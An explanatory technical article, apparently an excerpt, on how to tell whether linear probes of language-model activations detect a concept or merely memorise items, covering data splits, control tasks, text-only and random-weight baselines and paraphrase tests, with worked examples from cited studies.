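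The single-reply probe failed in the same way as Yen's. The two replies follow the same conversation, so their activations are similar but their labels are opposite. When the probe instead uses the difference between the activations, swapping the replies turns a − b into b − a, which reverses both the label and the sign of the probe's score. A probe that has memorised a pair in one order will therefore also get it right in the other.

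A score can also fall below chance when the test rows have no near-copies in the training set. In an online forum, a researcher described fitting truth probes to LLaMA-2-13B after shuffling the numbers within its weight matrices, which should destroy any knowledge of geography. The logistic regression probes were trained on 80% of the city statements and 80% of their negations. Some scored below 50% on the remaining statements.

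The researcher's tentative explanation was that the probes had learned about individual words. Suppose that India appears in ten statements, five true and five false, and that two of the ten go to the test set. If both are false, the training set contains five true statements about India and three false ones, so a probe that associates "India" with "true" gets both test statements wrong. If both are true, the same happens in reverse. If there is one of each, the training set is balanced and the probe can only guess. A classifier that relied entirely on the country would average about 28% accuracy. Balancing true and false statements across the whole dataset is normally good practice, but here it means that when the test set has more false statements about a country, the training set has more true ones, and vice versa.

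The researcher later used 10,000 inputs made from random text and no longer found accuracies far below 50%. That fits the explanation, since chance imbalances shrink as a dataset grows, but the new inputs also differed in content. Splitting by city would not have removed the problem, because many cities share a country.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the general effect. For each example, leave-one-out cross-validation trains a new classifier on all the others. With 50 true and 50 false statements, leaving out a true one leaves 49 true and 50 false, so a classifier that always predicts the more common label in its training set is wrong every time. The paper reports the same bias when several examples are left out together, and proposes rebalancing the training sets. For city statements, the equivalent would be to keep equal numbers of true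 and false statements for each country in the training set, or to hold out the whole country.

A test score well below chance is therefore a reason to check the split before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### Comparing seen and unseen items on equal terms

The gap in a probe's performance between seen and unseen items measures memorisation only if the two sets are otherwise alike. In ordinary text they aren't, because words missing from a training set are mostly rare. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) solves this problem for probes that predict a word's part of speech.

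The method randomly splits the training sentences into two halves and fits the probe on one. A word counts as seen if it occurs only in that half, and as unseen if it occurs only in the other. Words that occur in both are ignored. The method then tests the probe on separate sentences and measures recall as the gap between its accuracy on seen words and on unseen words. Only the random split determines whether a word is seen or unseen, so the words in the two sets should be equally common and equally difficult on average. The study repeated the procedure ten times with different splits.

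It applied the method to a network that translates Czech into English. For a linear classifier, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training sentences | Word embeddings, seen | Word embeddings, unseen | Output states, seen | Output states, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.0 | 82.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |

A word's embedding is the same vector wherever the word occurs, while its output state also depends on the sentence. Recall was much stronger when the word's vector was the same in training and test, as the additive model would suggest. For the embeddings, accuracy fell on seen words and rose on unseen words as the training set grew, which the additive model also predicts.

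The study also tried a small neural network as the probe and concluded that a stronger classifier memorises more. Its results support this only for the output states, where the gap at 30,000 sentences was 1.6 points for the neural network and zero for the linear classifier. For the embeddings, the neural network did better on unseen words and had the smaller gap at every training set size, for example 10.3 points against 17.1 at 500 sentences. Greater capacity therefore doesn't always mean that more of the score comes from recall.

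The method mostly measures recall of rare words. A word that occurs in k training sentences has about a (1/2)^k chance of counting as seen, and the same chance of counting as unseen. Each chance is 50% for a word in one sentence, about 3% for a word in five and about 0.1% for a word in ten.

Researchers who write their own statements can avoid this limitation. They can randomly split the items into a half used to fit the probe and a half left out, write a new version of every item with the same label, and compare the two halves' average scores, counting a score as positive when it falls on the correct side. In the additive model, the difference between these averages is exactly the item part.

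### When the language model has memorised the items

An item that the probe has not seen may still have been in the language model's training data. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small language models (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) on sentences of invented words such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." In these sentences, "blicket" always appears with the shape word "mundi", while the colour and texture words vary. A child who learns many such nouns may notice that shape defines a category and apply this rule to a new noun. Cacioli tested whether the models also learned the rule and applied it to new nouns.

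At the position where the model predicts the shape, a logistic regression probe was 99.2% accurate at identifying which of ten shapes belonged to a trained noun. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was 11.5%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The models always ranked the correct shape above a wrong one for trained nouns, but did so 50–52% of the time for new nouns.

The activations contain the shape. But the models had learned associations between particular nouns and shapes, and the probe's score cannot distinguish these from a general rule about categories. The shuffled-label baseline rules out a probe that merely recognises nouns only if the shuffle gives every sentence about a noun the same new shape. If each sentence's label were shuffled separately, the noun would no longer predict the label, and the baseline would be low whether or not the probe recognised nouns.

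The chance result on new nouns is not very surprising, because no learner could know the shape of a noun it had never seen. A follow-up test gave the model one example sentence about a new noun before asking about a noun's shape. The average rank of the correct shape improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example apparently made its shape word more likely in general, without linking it to the noun.

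Training had never updated the new nouns' vectors, and their activations were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Replacing their vectors with those of trained nouns lowered the similarity to 0.735. So the study shows that a probe can be nearly perfect even when the model has only stored associations, but it doesn't establish how these models would treat a new noun with a usable vector.

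Truth is a different case, since a model has to compare a statement with what it has stored. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model learns to store facts and compare statements with them. Their artificial dataset had 512 subjects, each with one correct attribute. Every training sequence consisted of a subject and an attribute, followed by a second subject and attribute. Both attributes were correct in 99% of sequences and random in the rest. A model could therefore predict the second attribute better if it encoded whether the first was correct.

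A one-layer transformer memorised practically all the correct attributes within the first 1,000 training batches. Logistic regression probes could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, when a linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly.

The paper's analysis of a simplified network suggests how the encoding arises. The network combines the attribute it has stored for the subject with the attribute in the sequence. When the two match, parts of the activation vector cancel, making it shorter. A normalisation step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. The probes on the trained transformer also worked only after normalisation.

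A linear truth probe fitted on some subjects can pass an item-level split only if the model, besides storing associations, compares each sequence with its memory and encodes the result in a similar way for different subjects. In the study, "true" means that the attribute is the one most often seen with the subject in training.

The two steps are less distinct in a large model trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, and how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false:

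| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 |

Here memorisation and truth encoding increase together, and the probe keeps improving after the early jump in memorisation. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because training keeps introducing new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the encoding in Pythia, so their mechanism is possible but may not be how large models develop it. The AUROC of 0.383 before any training is odd, since the network has not yet learned any facts. A dependence between training and test statements, like the one proposed for the shuffled LLaMA model, could produce it.

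### Probes that succeed on unseen entities

Researchers can control which items the probe and the model have seen by teaching the model the items. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) did this in *Fresh in memory* to find out whether a model's activations can be used to tell when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew about those people. Then they divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the facts about each group in turn.

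To test for a record of this order, they asked the model questions, such as what a string meant, in wording that was not used in fine-tuning. They fitted logistic regression probes on 80% of the people from two stages, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with five random splits. The probes distinguished people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. The model had been fine-tuned on facts about all of these people, but the probes had not been fitted on the people in the test set, so they could not have succeeded by recognising individual strings.

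Three control experiments gave 50%: mixing all six groups together from the start of fine-tuning, using a model with no fine-tuning, and shuffling the probe's labels. The first two make it unlikely that the strings themselves differed between groups in a way a probe could use.

The mean-difference direction gives a similar result, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues used it to describe the geometry, not to classify individual people. They subtracted the average activation for the last stage from the average for the first, and averaged this difference over several training runs and prompts. When they projected the average activations for all six stages onto this direction, the stages appeared in the order of training. Even a direction computed from only the fifth and sixth stages put the earlier four in the right order. That direction can't have encoded individual people from the first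 four stages, because it was computed without their activations.

The signal also seems to be tied to the people more than to particular training examples. In a two-stage variant where every person appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes were only about 60% accurate at identifying which stage a question came from.

### Attributes that new items share

The training-order probes pass a strict test for item recall, but the test does not show what they detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered simpler explanations, such as the length of the activation vector or the model's confidence in its next word. They trained new probes on data selected so that six statistics of the activations had nearly the same joint distribution in both classes, and did the same separately for seven statistics of the model's output. At most token positions, the new probes did about as well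 as probes trained on a random selection of the same size. Matching the classes on measures of the model's longer continuations lowered accuracy more consistently, but only by a few percentage points.

Those checks can exclude only attributes that someone thought to measure. Other experiments in the study showed that the direction doesn't encode only order. Fine-tuning again on an early group moved its average to the "most recent" end, and training one stage for 15 passes through the data instead of 5 moved that stage's average further toward that end. If one group had received more training than another, a probe could separate unseen people from the two groups without detecting when the model learned about them.

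With truth probes, the problem often appears when researchers change the dataset. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) fitted a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models answer truthfully, and tried it on eight other datasets, where its accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. Held-out TruthfulQA questions are new to the probe, but they share any peculiarities of how the dataset was built. The failure on the other datasets doesn't show which attribute the probe picked up, and the direction for truth could also differ between datasets.

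In Yen's study, the model wrote two versions of biographies of well-known people, one with vague wording and one with a year changed. Yen then split each biography into single claims and tested a mean-difference probe only on people left out of the fitting. The probe reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 1.00 on three comparisons between groups of claims. It may have scored well by detecting which version a claim came from, since one comparison was between accurate claims from the two versions and had no other difference to detect.

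In another comparison, the label almost always matched the version of the biography. Of 67 claims in which the model contradicted the biography from memory, 62 came from the version with the changed year. Of 158 claims that added details the biography never mentioned, 157 came from the vague version. A probe that detected only the version would classify 97% of these claims correctly. Testing it on people left out of training would not lower that figure, because both versions exist for nearly everyone in the dataset.

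## Baselines for separation unrelated to the concept

In Yen's comparison, a classifier given only the version of the biography each claim came from would have been 97% accurate. That figure is a baseline, a score a classifier could reach without the concept. It was easy to calculate because the dataset recorded the version of every biography. Researchers usually don't know which attribute to suspect, so they replace part of the experiment with something that lacks the concept and check how much of the score remains.

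| Baseline | What changes | What a high score means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | Each item gets one random label | The probe can memorise these items | Whether it did so with the real labels |
| Text-only classifier | Word or letter counts replace activations | The wording predicts the label | Attributes that such counts don't capture |
| Random network | Random weights replace trained ones | The tokens and the architecture are enough | Attributes other than the concept that the model learned in training |
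| Second contrast | Other negative examples replace the positive ones | Texts differ consistently even without the concept | Differences found only between the real classes |
| Shuffled labels | Each training row gets a random label | The split leaks, or the test set is very small | Item recall and correlated attributes |

### One random label per item

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech. In the real task, the probe chooses one of 45 tags for each word in a sentence. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Walk" is a verb in "they walk home" and a noun in "a long walk", but its control tag might be "adjective" in both. Nothing about English connects a word to its control tag, so the probe has to identify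 the word and remember the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 words from two equally common classes, and 950 of them also occur in the training set. On the control task, a probe that remembers every training word gets those 950 right and about half of the other 50 by guessing, so the ceiling is about 97.5%. Suppose also that a linear probe and a neural network both reach 96% on the real labels, while on the control labels the linear probe reaches 70% and the network 95%. Selectivity is then 26 percentage points for the linear probe and 1 for the network. Memorising words could account for nearly all of the network's score, but much less of the linear probe's.

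The results for ELMo's first layer looked much like this:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes performed almost identically on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, hardly changed the larger network's selectivity. Even the linear probe, a form of logistic regression, recovered 71% of the random tags.

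A control task for a mean-difference probe needs two classes. In the running example, a researcher can toss a coin for each city–country pair, give the result to every wording of that pair, fit the probe on the original sentences and test it on rewordings. With the values used before (D = 100, s² = 1, r = 0.5 and |c|² = 1), the additive model predicts:

| Items per class | Real labels, seen items | Control labels, seen items | Selectivity | Real labels, unseen items |
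|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 87% | 5 | 66% |
| 50 | 86% | 69% | 17 | 76% |
| 200 | 84% | 60% | 24 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 54% | 30 | 84% |

Selectivity rises from 5 to 30 points although the activations are the same throughout, so it can't be used to compare datasets of different sizes. It also understates the concept's contribution when there are few items. With ten items per class, selectivity is only 5 points, but the probe is 16 points above chance on unseen items. Recall already gets most of the seen items right, so the concept can add little to accuracy on them.

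Hewitt and Liang found the opposite trend, with selectivity rising when they trained on fewer sentences. They suggest that tagging takes fewer examples to learn than the control task. Their test set was also ordinary text, so a smaller training set would have left more test words unseen and lowered the highest possible accuracy on the control task. The table, in contrast, covers only items seen in training.

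With an item-level split, no probe can predict the control labels of the test items. Control accuracy is therefore 50% on average and selectivity is accuracy minus 50 percentage points, so the control task serves only as a check for leaks. It is more useful when the same items inevitably appear in both sets, as common words do in any two samples of text.

Shuffling the labels row by row is a weaker test because a low score can't rule out item recall, as in Cacioli's study of invented nouns.

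### The look-up table objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best solver of a control task is a look-up table with no learned parameters. If a word occurs in the training set, the table returns its tag, and otherwise it returns the most common tag. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test words not in the training set) × (error rate of always guessing the most common tag)

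For the 1,000-word example this is 1 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%, the same as the ceiling. Choosing a probe for high selectivity therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since knowing a language includes remembering words. They add that the control task doesn't resemble language, because it gives "love" a single tag even though the word can be a noun or a verb.

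"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" treats probing as a way to measure how much information the activations carry about the label. Any probe gives only a lower bound on this amount, so the most accurate probe is the best one, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that extracts linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task.

This is a good argument against using selectivity to rank probes when the goal is to measure information. But no two sentences should produce exactly the same activations, so the activations contain as much information about a word's tag as the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about the model. Models can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the information, but they leave the definition of "easily" to future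 work.

The objection matters little when the goal is to detect item recall. A look-up table solves the control task, so control accuracy measures how well a probe can act as one. A table of known cities is useless in a monitor that has to judge new statements. Control accuracy is therefore still worth reporting next to the real score, for the same probe and layer, as an estimate of how much the probe could have memorised. It can't show that the probe did memorise the items, because a probe able to memorise every item may still have found a general rule.

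Control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on GPT-2 small with its trained weights and with random ones. With random weights, the control accuracy of logistic regression fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and that of a neural network probe from 69.6% to 45.7%. The labels and probes were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from how easily a probe could tell words apart in the activations, although Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe itself could learn a control task. A control accuracy measured in one model may therefore not hold in another.

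### Replacing the activations with text

Pimentel and colleagues prefer a baseline that keeps the real labels and replaces the activation with a vector that is the same for a word in every sentence. They compared BERT, a transformer model that reads whole sentences, with fastText, which supplies such word vectors. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT's activations, 0.39 bits with the fastText vectors, and 0.64 bits with vectors that began as a random code for each word.

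Most of the information about the tag was available from the word alone. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, since its activation identifies the word, but a probe with limited training data may fail to extract everything. BERT did better in all eleven languages at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, but its lead was at most 12% of the original uncertainty.

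For probes that classify whole prompts, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared such classifiers with logistic regression probes for harmful requests in four models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each classifier on a group left out of its training data.

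A text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.679 using single words and 0.680 using single words and pairs of adjacent words. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, close to chance. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so in this dataset they used something that the counts did not capture.

Their lead was smaller on prompts from another source. Tsatsos fitted the probes and the text classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful:

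| Test prompts | Best text-only classifier | Probes in four models |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, groups left out of fitting | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
| OR-Bench | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which is correlated with toxicity. Leaving out whole groups of prompts would not reveal this.

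The XSTest baseline didn't expose it either. The text classifier learned from only 450 prompts, and counts of character sequences are a poor measure of whether a request sounds dangerous. XSTest was also designed so that individual words would reveal little about whether a prompt is safe, which keeps the text-only score low. A probe that beats such a classifier isn't simply relying on vocabulary, but a text encoder trained on large amounts of other writing would be a harder test. Tsatsos also cites work by Cheng Wang and colleagues in which word-count classifiers matched probes at detecting malicious inputs, and both failed on new kinds of data.

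### Random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, but it doesn't erase its input. Each token still has its own vector, and attention still mixes the vectors of neighbouring tokens, so a probe can recognise words and some combinations of them. On five tasks, Li and colleagues found these accuracies for logistic regression on GPT-2:

| Task | Always guessing the most common label | Random weights | Trained weights |
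|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6% | 38.8% | 89.6% |
| Type of phrase | 35.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% |
| Type of named entity | 15.9% | 29.8% | 87.8% |
| Role in the event described | 33.4% | 48.0% | 77.4% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.2% |

On the first four tasks, the random network scores well above the simplest guess, so the usual comparison with chance would overstate what the trained model has learned. On the last task, the trained model scores only 3 points higher than always guessing the most common label.

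Subtracting a random network's score from a trained network's can understate what training added, because the probe may rely on different information in each. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through recurrent layers with random weights and fitted a linear probe for parts of speech. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, against 96.6% for the trained second layer, but its control accuracy was 75.7% with the random layers and 65.2% with the trained one. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the probe relying more on word identity in the random network and more on properties that ELMo had learned in the trained one.

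Random networks and control tasks can also rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues' method trains up to 200 artificial tokens, placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself produces the label. When GPT-2 had random weights, the method's part-of-speech accuracy was 13.1%, barely above always guessing the most common tag, so it seemed to learn almost nothing on its own. With trained weights, it scored 74.5% on the control task, and its selectivity was 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for logistic regression. The trained network probably helps the method to memorise, which a test with random weights can't reveal.

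A random network also cannot reveal a correlated attribute that the model learns in training. For example, it does not encode how often "Toronto" and "Canada" occur together, so a truth probe could easily beat this baseline by detecting such associations.

### A probe for memorised passages

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, combined several of these baselines to study whether a model's activations show that it has memorised a passage. The concept here is the language model's memorisation, which can be confounded with the probe's own recall of particular passages.

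Pythia-70M can reproduce the opening of the MIT software licence almost word for word. Rupa and Andy wrote a control in the same style that the model had not memorised, beginning "Permission is explicitly denied" where the licence grants permission. Logistic regression separated one memorised passage from one control with an accuracy of 1.000 in every model they tested. But the two texts contain different tokens, and that difference alone is enough for the probe to separate them.

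They therefore tested the probe on passages it had not been fitted to. Each passage had a memorised original and a paraphrase, and they placed the same 24 neutral openings before both, which gave 48 versions per passage. At every layer, they fitted logistic regression to the final token's activations for all but one passage, with originals as positive examples and paraphrases as negative ones. They then tested it on every version of the remaining passage, repeated this for each passage and averaged the results.

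This is an item-level split, so the probe can't succeed by recognising a passage. It could still detect something that all the paraphrases share and the originals lack. To estimate this, Rupa and Andy wrote a second paraphrase of every passage and repeated the procedure with one paraphrase as the positive example and the other as the negative one. The model has memorised neither, so any separation must have another source. They subtract this accuracy from the original one:

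gap = accuracy for original against paraphrase − accuracy for paraphrase against paraphrase

For Pythia-70M, with eight passages, the results were:

| Layer | Shuffled labels | Paraphrase against paraphrase | Original against paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.563 | +0.063 |
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.533 | 0.648 | +0.116 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.568 | 0.875 | +0.307 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.503 | 0.794 | +0.291 |
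| 4 | 0.526 | 0.494 | 0.924 | +0.430 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.891 | +0.403 |
| 6 | 0.549 | 0.455 | 0.992 | +0.537 |

The mean gap over the layers after the embedding was +0.347. It was +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium, with seven passages, and +0.297 for Mistral-7B, with five. The second contrast made little difference in Pythia-70M but mattered in the larger models. In their middle layers, a probe distinguished two paraphrases of a new passage with about 0.7 accuracy for GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 for Mistral-7B. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 0.5. If shuffled labels had been the only baseline, all of that separation would have been counted as evidence of memorisation.

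The second contrast measures a transformation marker, here the trace of one style of paraphrase. But it compares two altered texts, while the main test compares an altered text with an original. If rewriting a well-known licence makes it slightly awkward, both paraphrases will be awkward, and the subtraction won't remove the difference in awkwardness between paraphrase and original.

A random network gives an idea of how much the subtraction leaves behind. Rupa and Andy repeated the test on Pythia-70M with random weights, using a stricter set of seven passages. This network has memorised nothing, so a perfect subtraction would leave a gap of about zero. The mean gap was +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model on the same passages, so nearly three fifths of the average gap doesn't require training.

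The two networks did differ in how the gap changed with depth. In the random network, it was largest in the first layer, at +0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. In the trained network, it reached +0.643 in the fourth layer and was still +0.241 in the last. Rupa and Andy base their argument on the deeper layers, which seems right. The averages of +0.191 and +0.297 for the larger models are harder to interpret, because the random-network test covered only Pythia-70M.

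The sets of passages are also tiny. In Mistral-7B, a single passage determines a fifth of the accuracy, and adding neutral openings doesn't create new passages. Rupa and Andy therefore built a set of 30 passages from the Pile, the public collection of text on which Pythia was trained. They scored 4,000 documents by the share of tokens that matched Pythia-70M's top prediction. The 30 highest-scoring passages, which averaged 98%, served as the memorised set. The controls were real documents from the same parts of the Pile, which averaged 35%.

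The largest gap was +0.413, in the third layer, and it stayed between +0.362 and +0.459 whichever passage the researchers left out. Accuracy in that layer was 0.965. With permuted labels it averaged 0.556, which is above 0.5 because for this test they counted a probe with reversed predictions as if it were correct. The result doesn't depend on one or two passages, or on paraphrases they wrote themselves. But 28 of the 30 passages came from GitHub, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of text.

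Rupa and Andy also tested simpler explanations. In GPT-2 Medium, they applied the layer-21 probe to 19 legal passages that the model had not memorised. It labelled 15% of them as memorised, so it doesn't just detect legal language in that layer. In Pythia-70M, they matched 12 memorised and control continuations for the tokens they contained. Held-out accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.73 after the embedding layer. This test used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but wording may account for a good part of the higher scores.

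None of these tests controls for how predictable the text is, which is correlated with memorisation. In the smaller sets, the memorised passages had to have a high average probability under the model, and in the seven-passage set the controls also had to have a low average probability. In the Pile set, the model predicted the next token correctly far more often in the memorised passages. Repetitive code can be easy to predict even if the model has never seen it, and a probe that detected predictable text would pass the tests on new passages. A better comparison would use memorised and unmemorised texts that the model predicts equally well.

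### Word identity and the choice of layer

In transformers, word identity is generally easiest to read near the input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* used linear regression to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the activation at the word's last token. These are some of the accuracies for English:

| Model | Embedding | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
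| BERT Base | 86% | 77% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98% | 93% | 87% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 95% | 77% | 81% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 75% |

The decline is steep in BERT Base but small and uneven in Llama-3-8B. Over the same layers, accuracy for grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, stayed above 90%. According to the study, the difficulty of the task could explain part of the decline, because there are far more base forms than grammatical categories and most errors involve rare words.

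Control tasks show the difference between layers more clearly. At the embedding layer of Llama-3-8B, a probe for grammatical form was 91% accurate with the real labels and 87% accurate when each word form had a random label. A quarter of the way through the network, the figures were 97% and 46%. Memorising word forms could therefore account for nearly all of the probe's accuracy at the embedding layer.

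Selectivity is much less informative when the task is to identify the base form itself, because identifying a word and remembering its random label are nearly the same task. We should expect a small difference between them even when word identity is easy to read. The selectivity below 0.2 throughout the English models is therefore weak evidence for the study's interpretation that surface correlations produce most of the accuracy.

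If a researcher picks the layer with the highest accuracy on a row-level split, the choice may favour layers where items are easy to recognise. Take two layers in the additive model, with 50 items per class, D = 100 and s² = 1:

| Layer | Concept strength, \|c\|² | Correlation between versions, r | Seen items, reworded | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.25 | 0.9 | 85% | 59% |
| Later | 1 | 0.3 | 82% | 76% |

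The row-level split would select the early layer, although the concept is four times stronger in the later one. Hewitt and Liang describe a similar case in ELMo. Probes on the first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they also did better on the control task (71.2% against 65.2%). The first layer's small advantage may therefore come from word identity.

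Avoiding early layers isn't enough for probes that classify whole statements. *Model Internal Sleuthing* read each activation at the word in question, whereas Marks and Tegmark read it at the full stop. A full stop has the same embedding in every sentence, and only attention can bring it information about the city and country. Rupa and Andy's results for Pythia-70M fit this pattern, with final-token accuracy of only 0.563 at the embedding. Item identity may therefore become easier to read at such a position over the first few layers, so a researcher has to measure it at that position.

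A second item-level split, inside the training set, gives a safer choice of layer. Tsatsos used this method with mean-difference probes, holding out each of eight groups of prompts in turn. Each time, Tsatsos fitted a probe at every layer on six of the remaining seven groups and scored it on the seventh, repeated this until each of the seven had been used for scoring, and picked the layer with the best average score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which group was held out, so the best layer for one set of prompts may not be the best for another.

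## Rewording and reformatting the input without changing the label

Researchers often check a probe by paraphrasing its inputs, but this can't rule out item recognition when the same items were used to fit the probe. "Toronto is a city in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada" contain the same city-country pair, so a probe that recognises the pair will score both highly.

The test also gets easier as the paraphrase gets closer to the original. In the additive model with D = 100, ten items per class and no concept in the activations, the probe's accuracy on paraphrases of its training items depends on the correlation r between the two versions of an item. It classifies 98% correctly at r = 0.9, 87% at r = 0.5 and 67% at r = 0.2. On paraphrases of unseen items, its accuracy is 50% at all three correlations.

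Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, measured this effect with logistic regression probes for harmful content in two models that screen prompts for safety. When they fitted the probes on plain prompts and tested them on altered versions of the same prompts, the highest AUROC was 0.985. That figure fell to 0.845 when they fitted the probe on half the prompts and tested it on altered versions of the other half. A smaller fitting set could explain part of the drop, so they also compared seen and unseen prompts for the same probe. AUROC was 0.15 to 0.24 higher on seen prompts in seven cases where the alteration left the text recoverable, and at most 0.05 higher where the underlying language model couldn't recover the text at all.

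Even without that comparison, the scores suggested that the probe was recognising individual items. It reached 0.985 on altered prompts, but a cross-validated probe at the same layer and position reached only 0.935 on new plain prompts. Altering a prompt shouldn't make its content easier to detect.

Item recall doesn't always contribute to a probe's score, even when a dataset contains many versions of each item. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect corrupted reasoning in five models. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003.

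### Testing both seen and unseen items

A paraphrase test becomes informative when researchers transform unseen items as well:

1. Split the items into a fitting set and a test set, and fit the probe on the original versions of the fitting items.
2. Apply the same transformation to every item in both sets and both classes. If only the true statements are reworded, the transformation marker itself predicts the label.
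3. Check that the new versions still deserve their labels and that the rewriting has added nothing else.
4. Score the original and transformed versions of both sets. For each of the four groups, report accuracy at the old threshold and AUROC calculated within that group.
5. Fit a second probe on the transformed fitting items and test it on the transformed test items.

The first probe's scores separate item recall from sensitivity to format:

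| The score reflects | Seen, original | Seen, transformed | Unseen, original | Unseen, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | high | high | high | high |
| Item recall | high | above chance | chance | chance |
| An attribute that the transformation removes | high | chance | high | chance |
| An attribute that the transformation keeps | high | high | high | high |

A probe that recalls individual items does worse on unseen items than on seen ones, and a probe that is sensitive to format does worse on transformed inputs than on the originals. If the transformation gives inputs the format of the opposite class, accuracy in the third row falls below chance on both transformed sets. The first and last rows are identical, so a label-preserving transformation can't distinguish the concept from an attribute that the transformation leaves unchanged.

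The second probe helps to explain a low score on unseen items:

| First probe, accuracy | First probe, AUROC | Second probe, AUROC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | stays high | stays high | The marker moved the scores across the threshold |
| falls | falls | stays high | The classes still separate, but along another direction |
| falls | falls | falls | A linear probe can no longer separate the classes well |

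In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed the word order, or translated the statements into French and Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on each transformed dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a logistic regression probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple original statements. The AUROC fell as the transformed text became less predictable to the model. An outdated threshold or direction can't explain this drop, because each dataset had its own probe. Some of the loss may come from the transformations themselves, since a typo in a country's name can make a statement impossible to judge.

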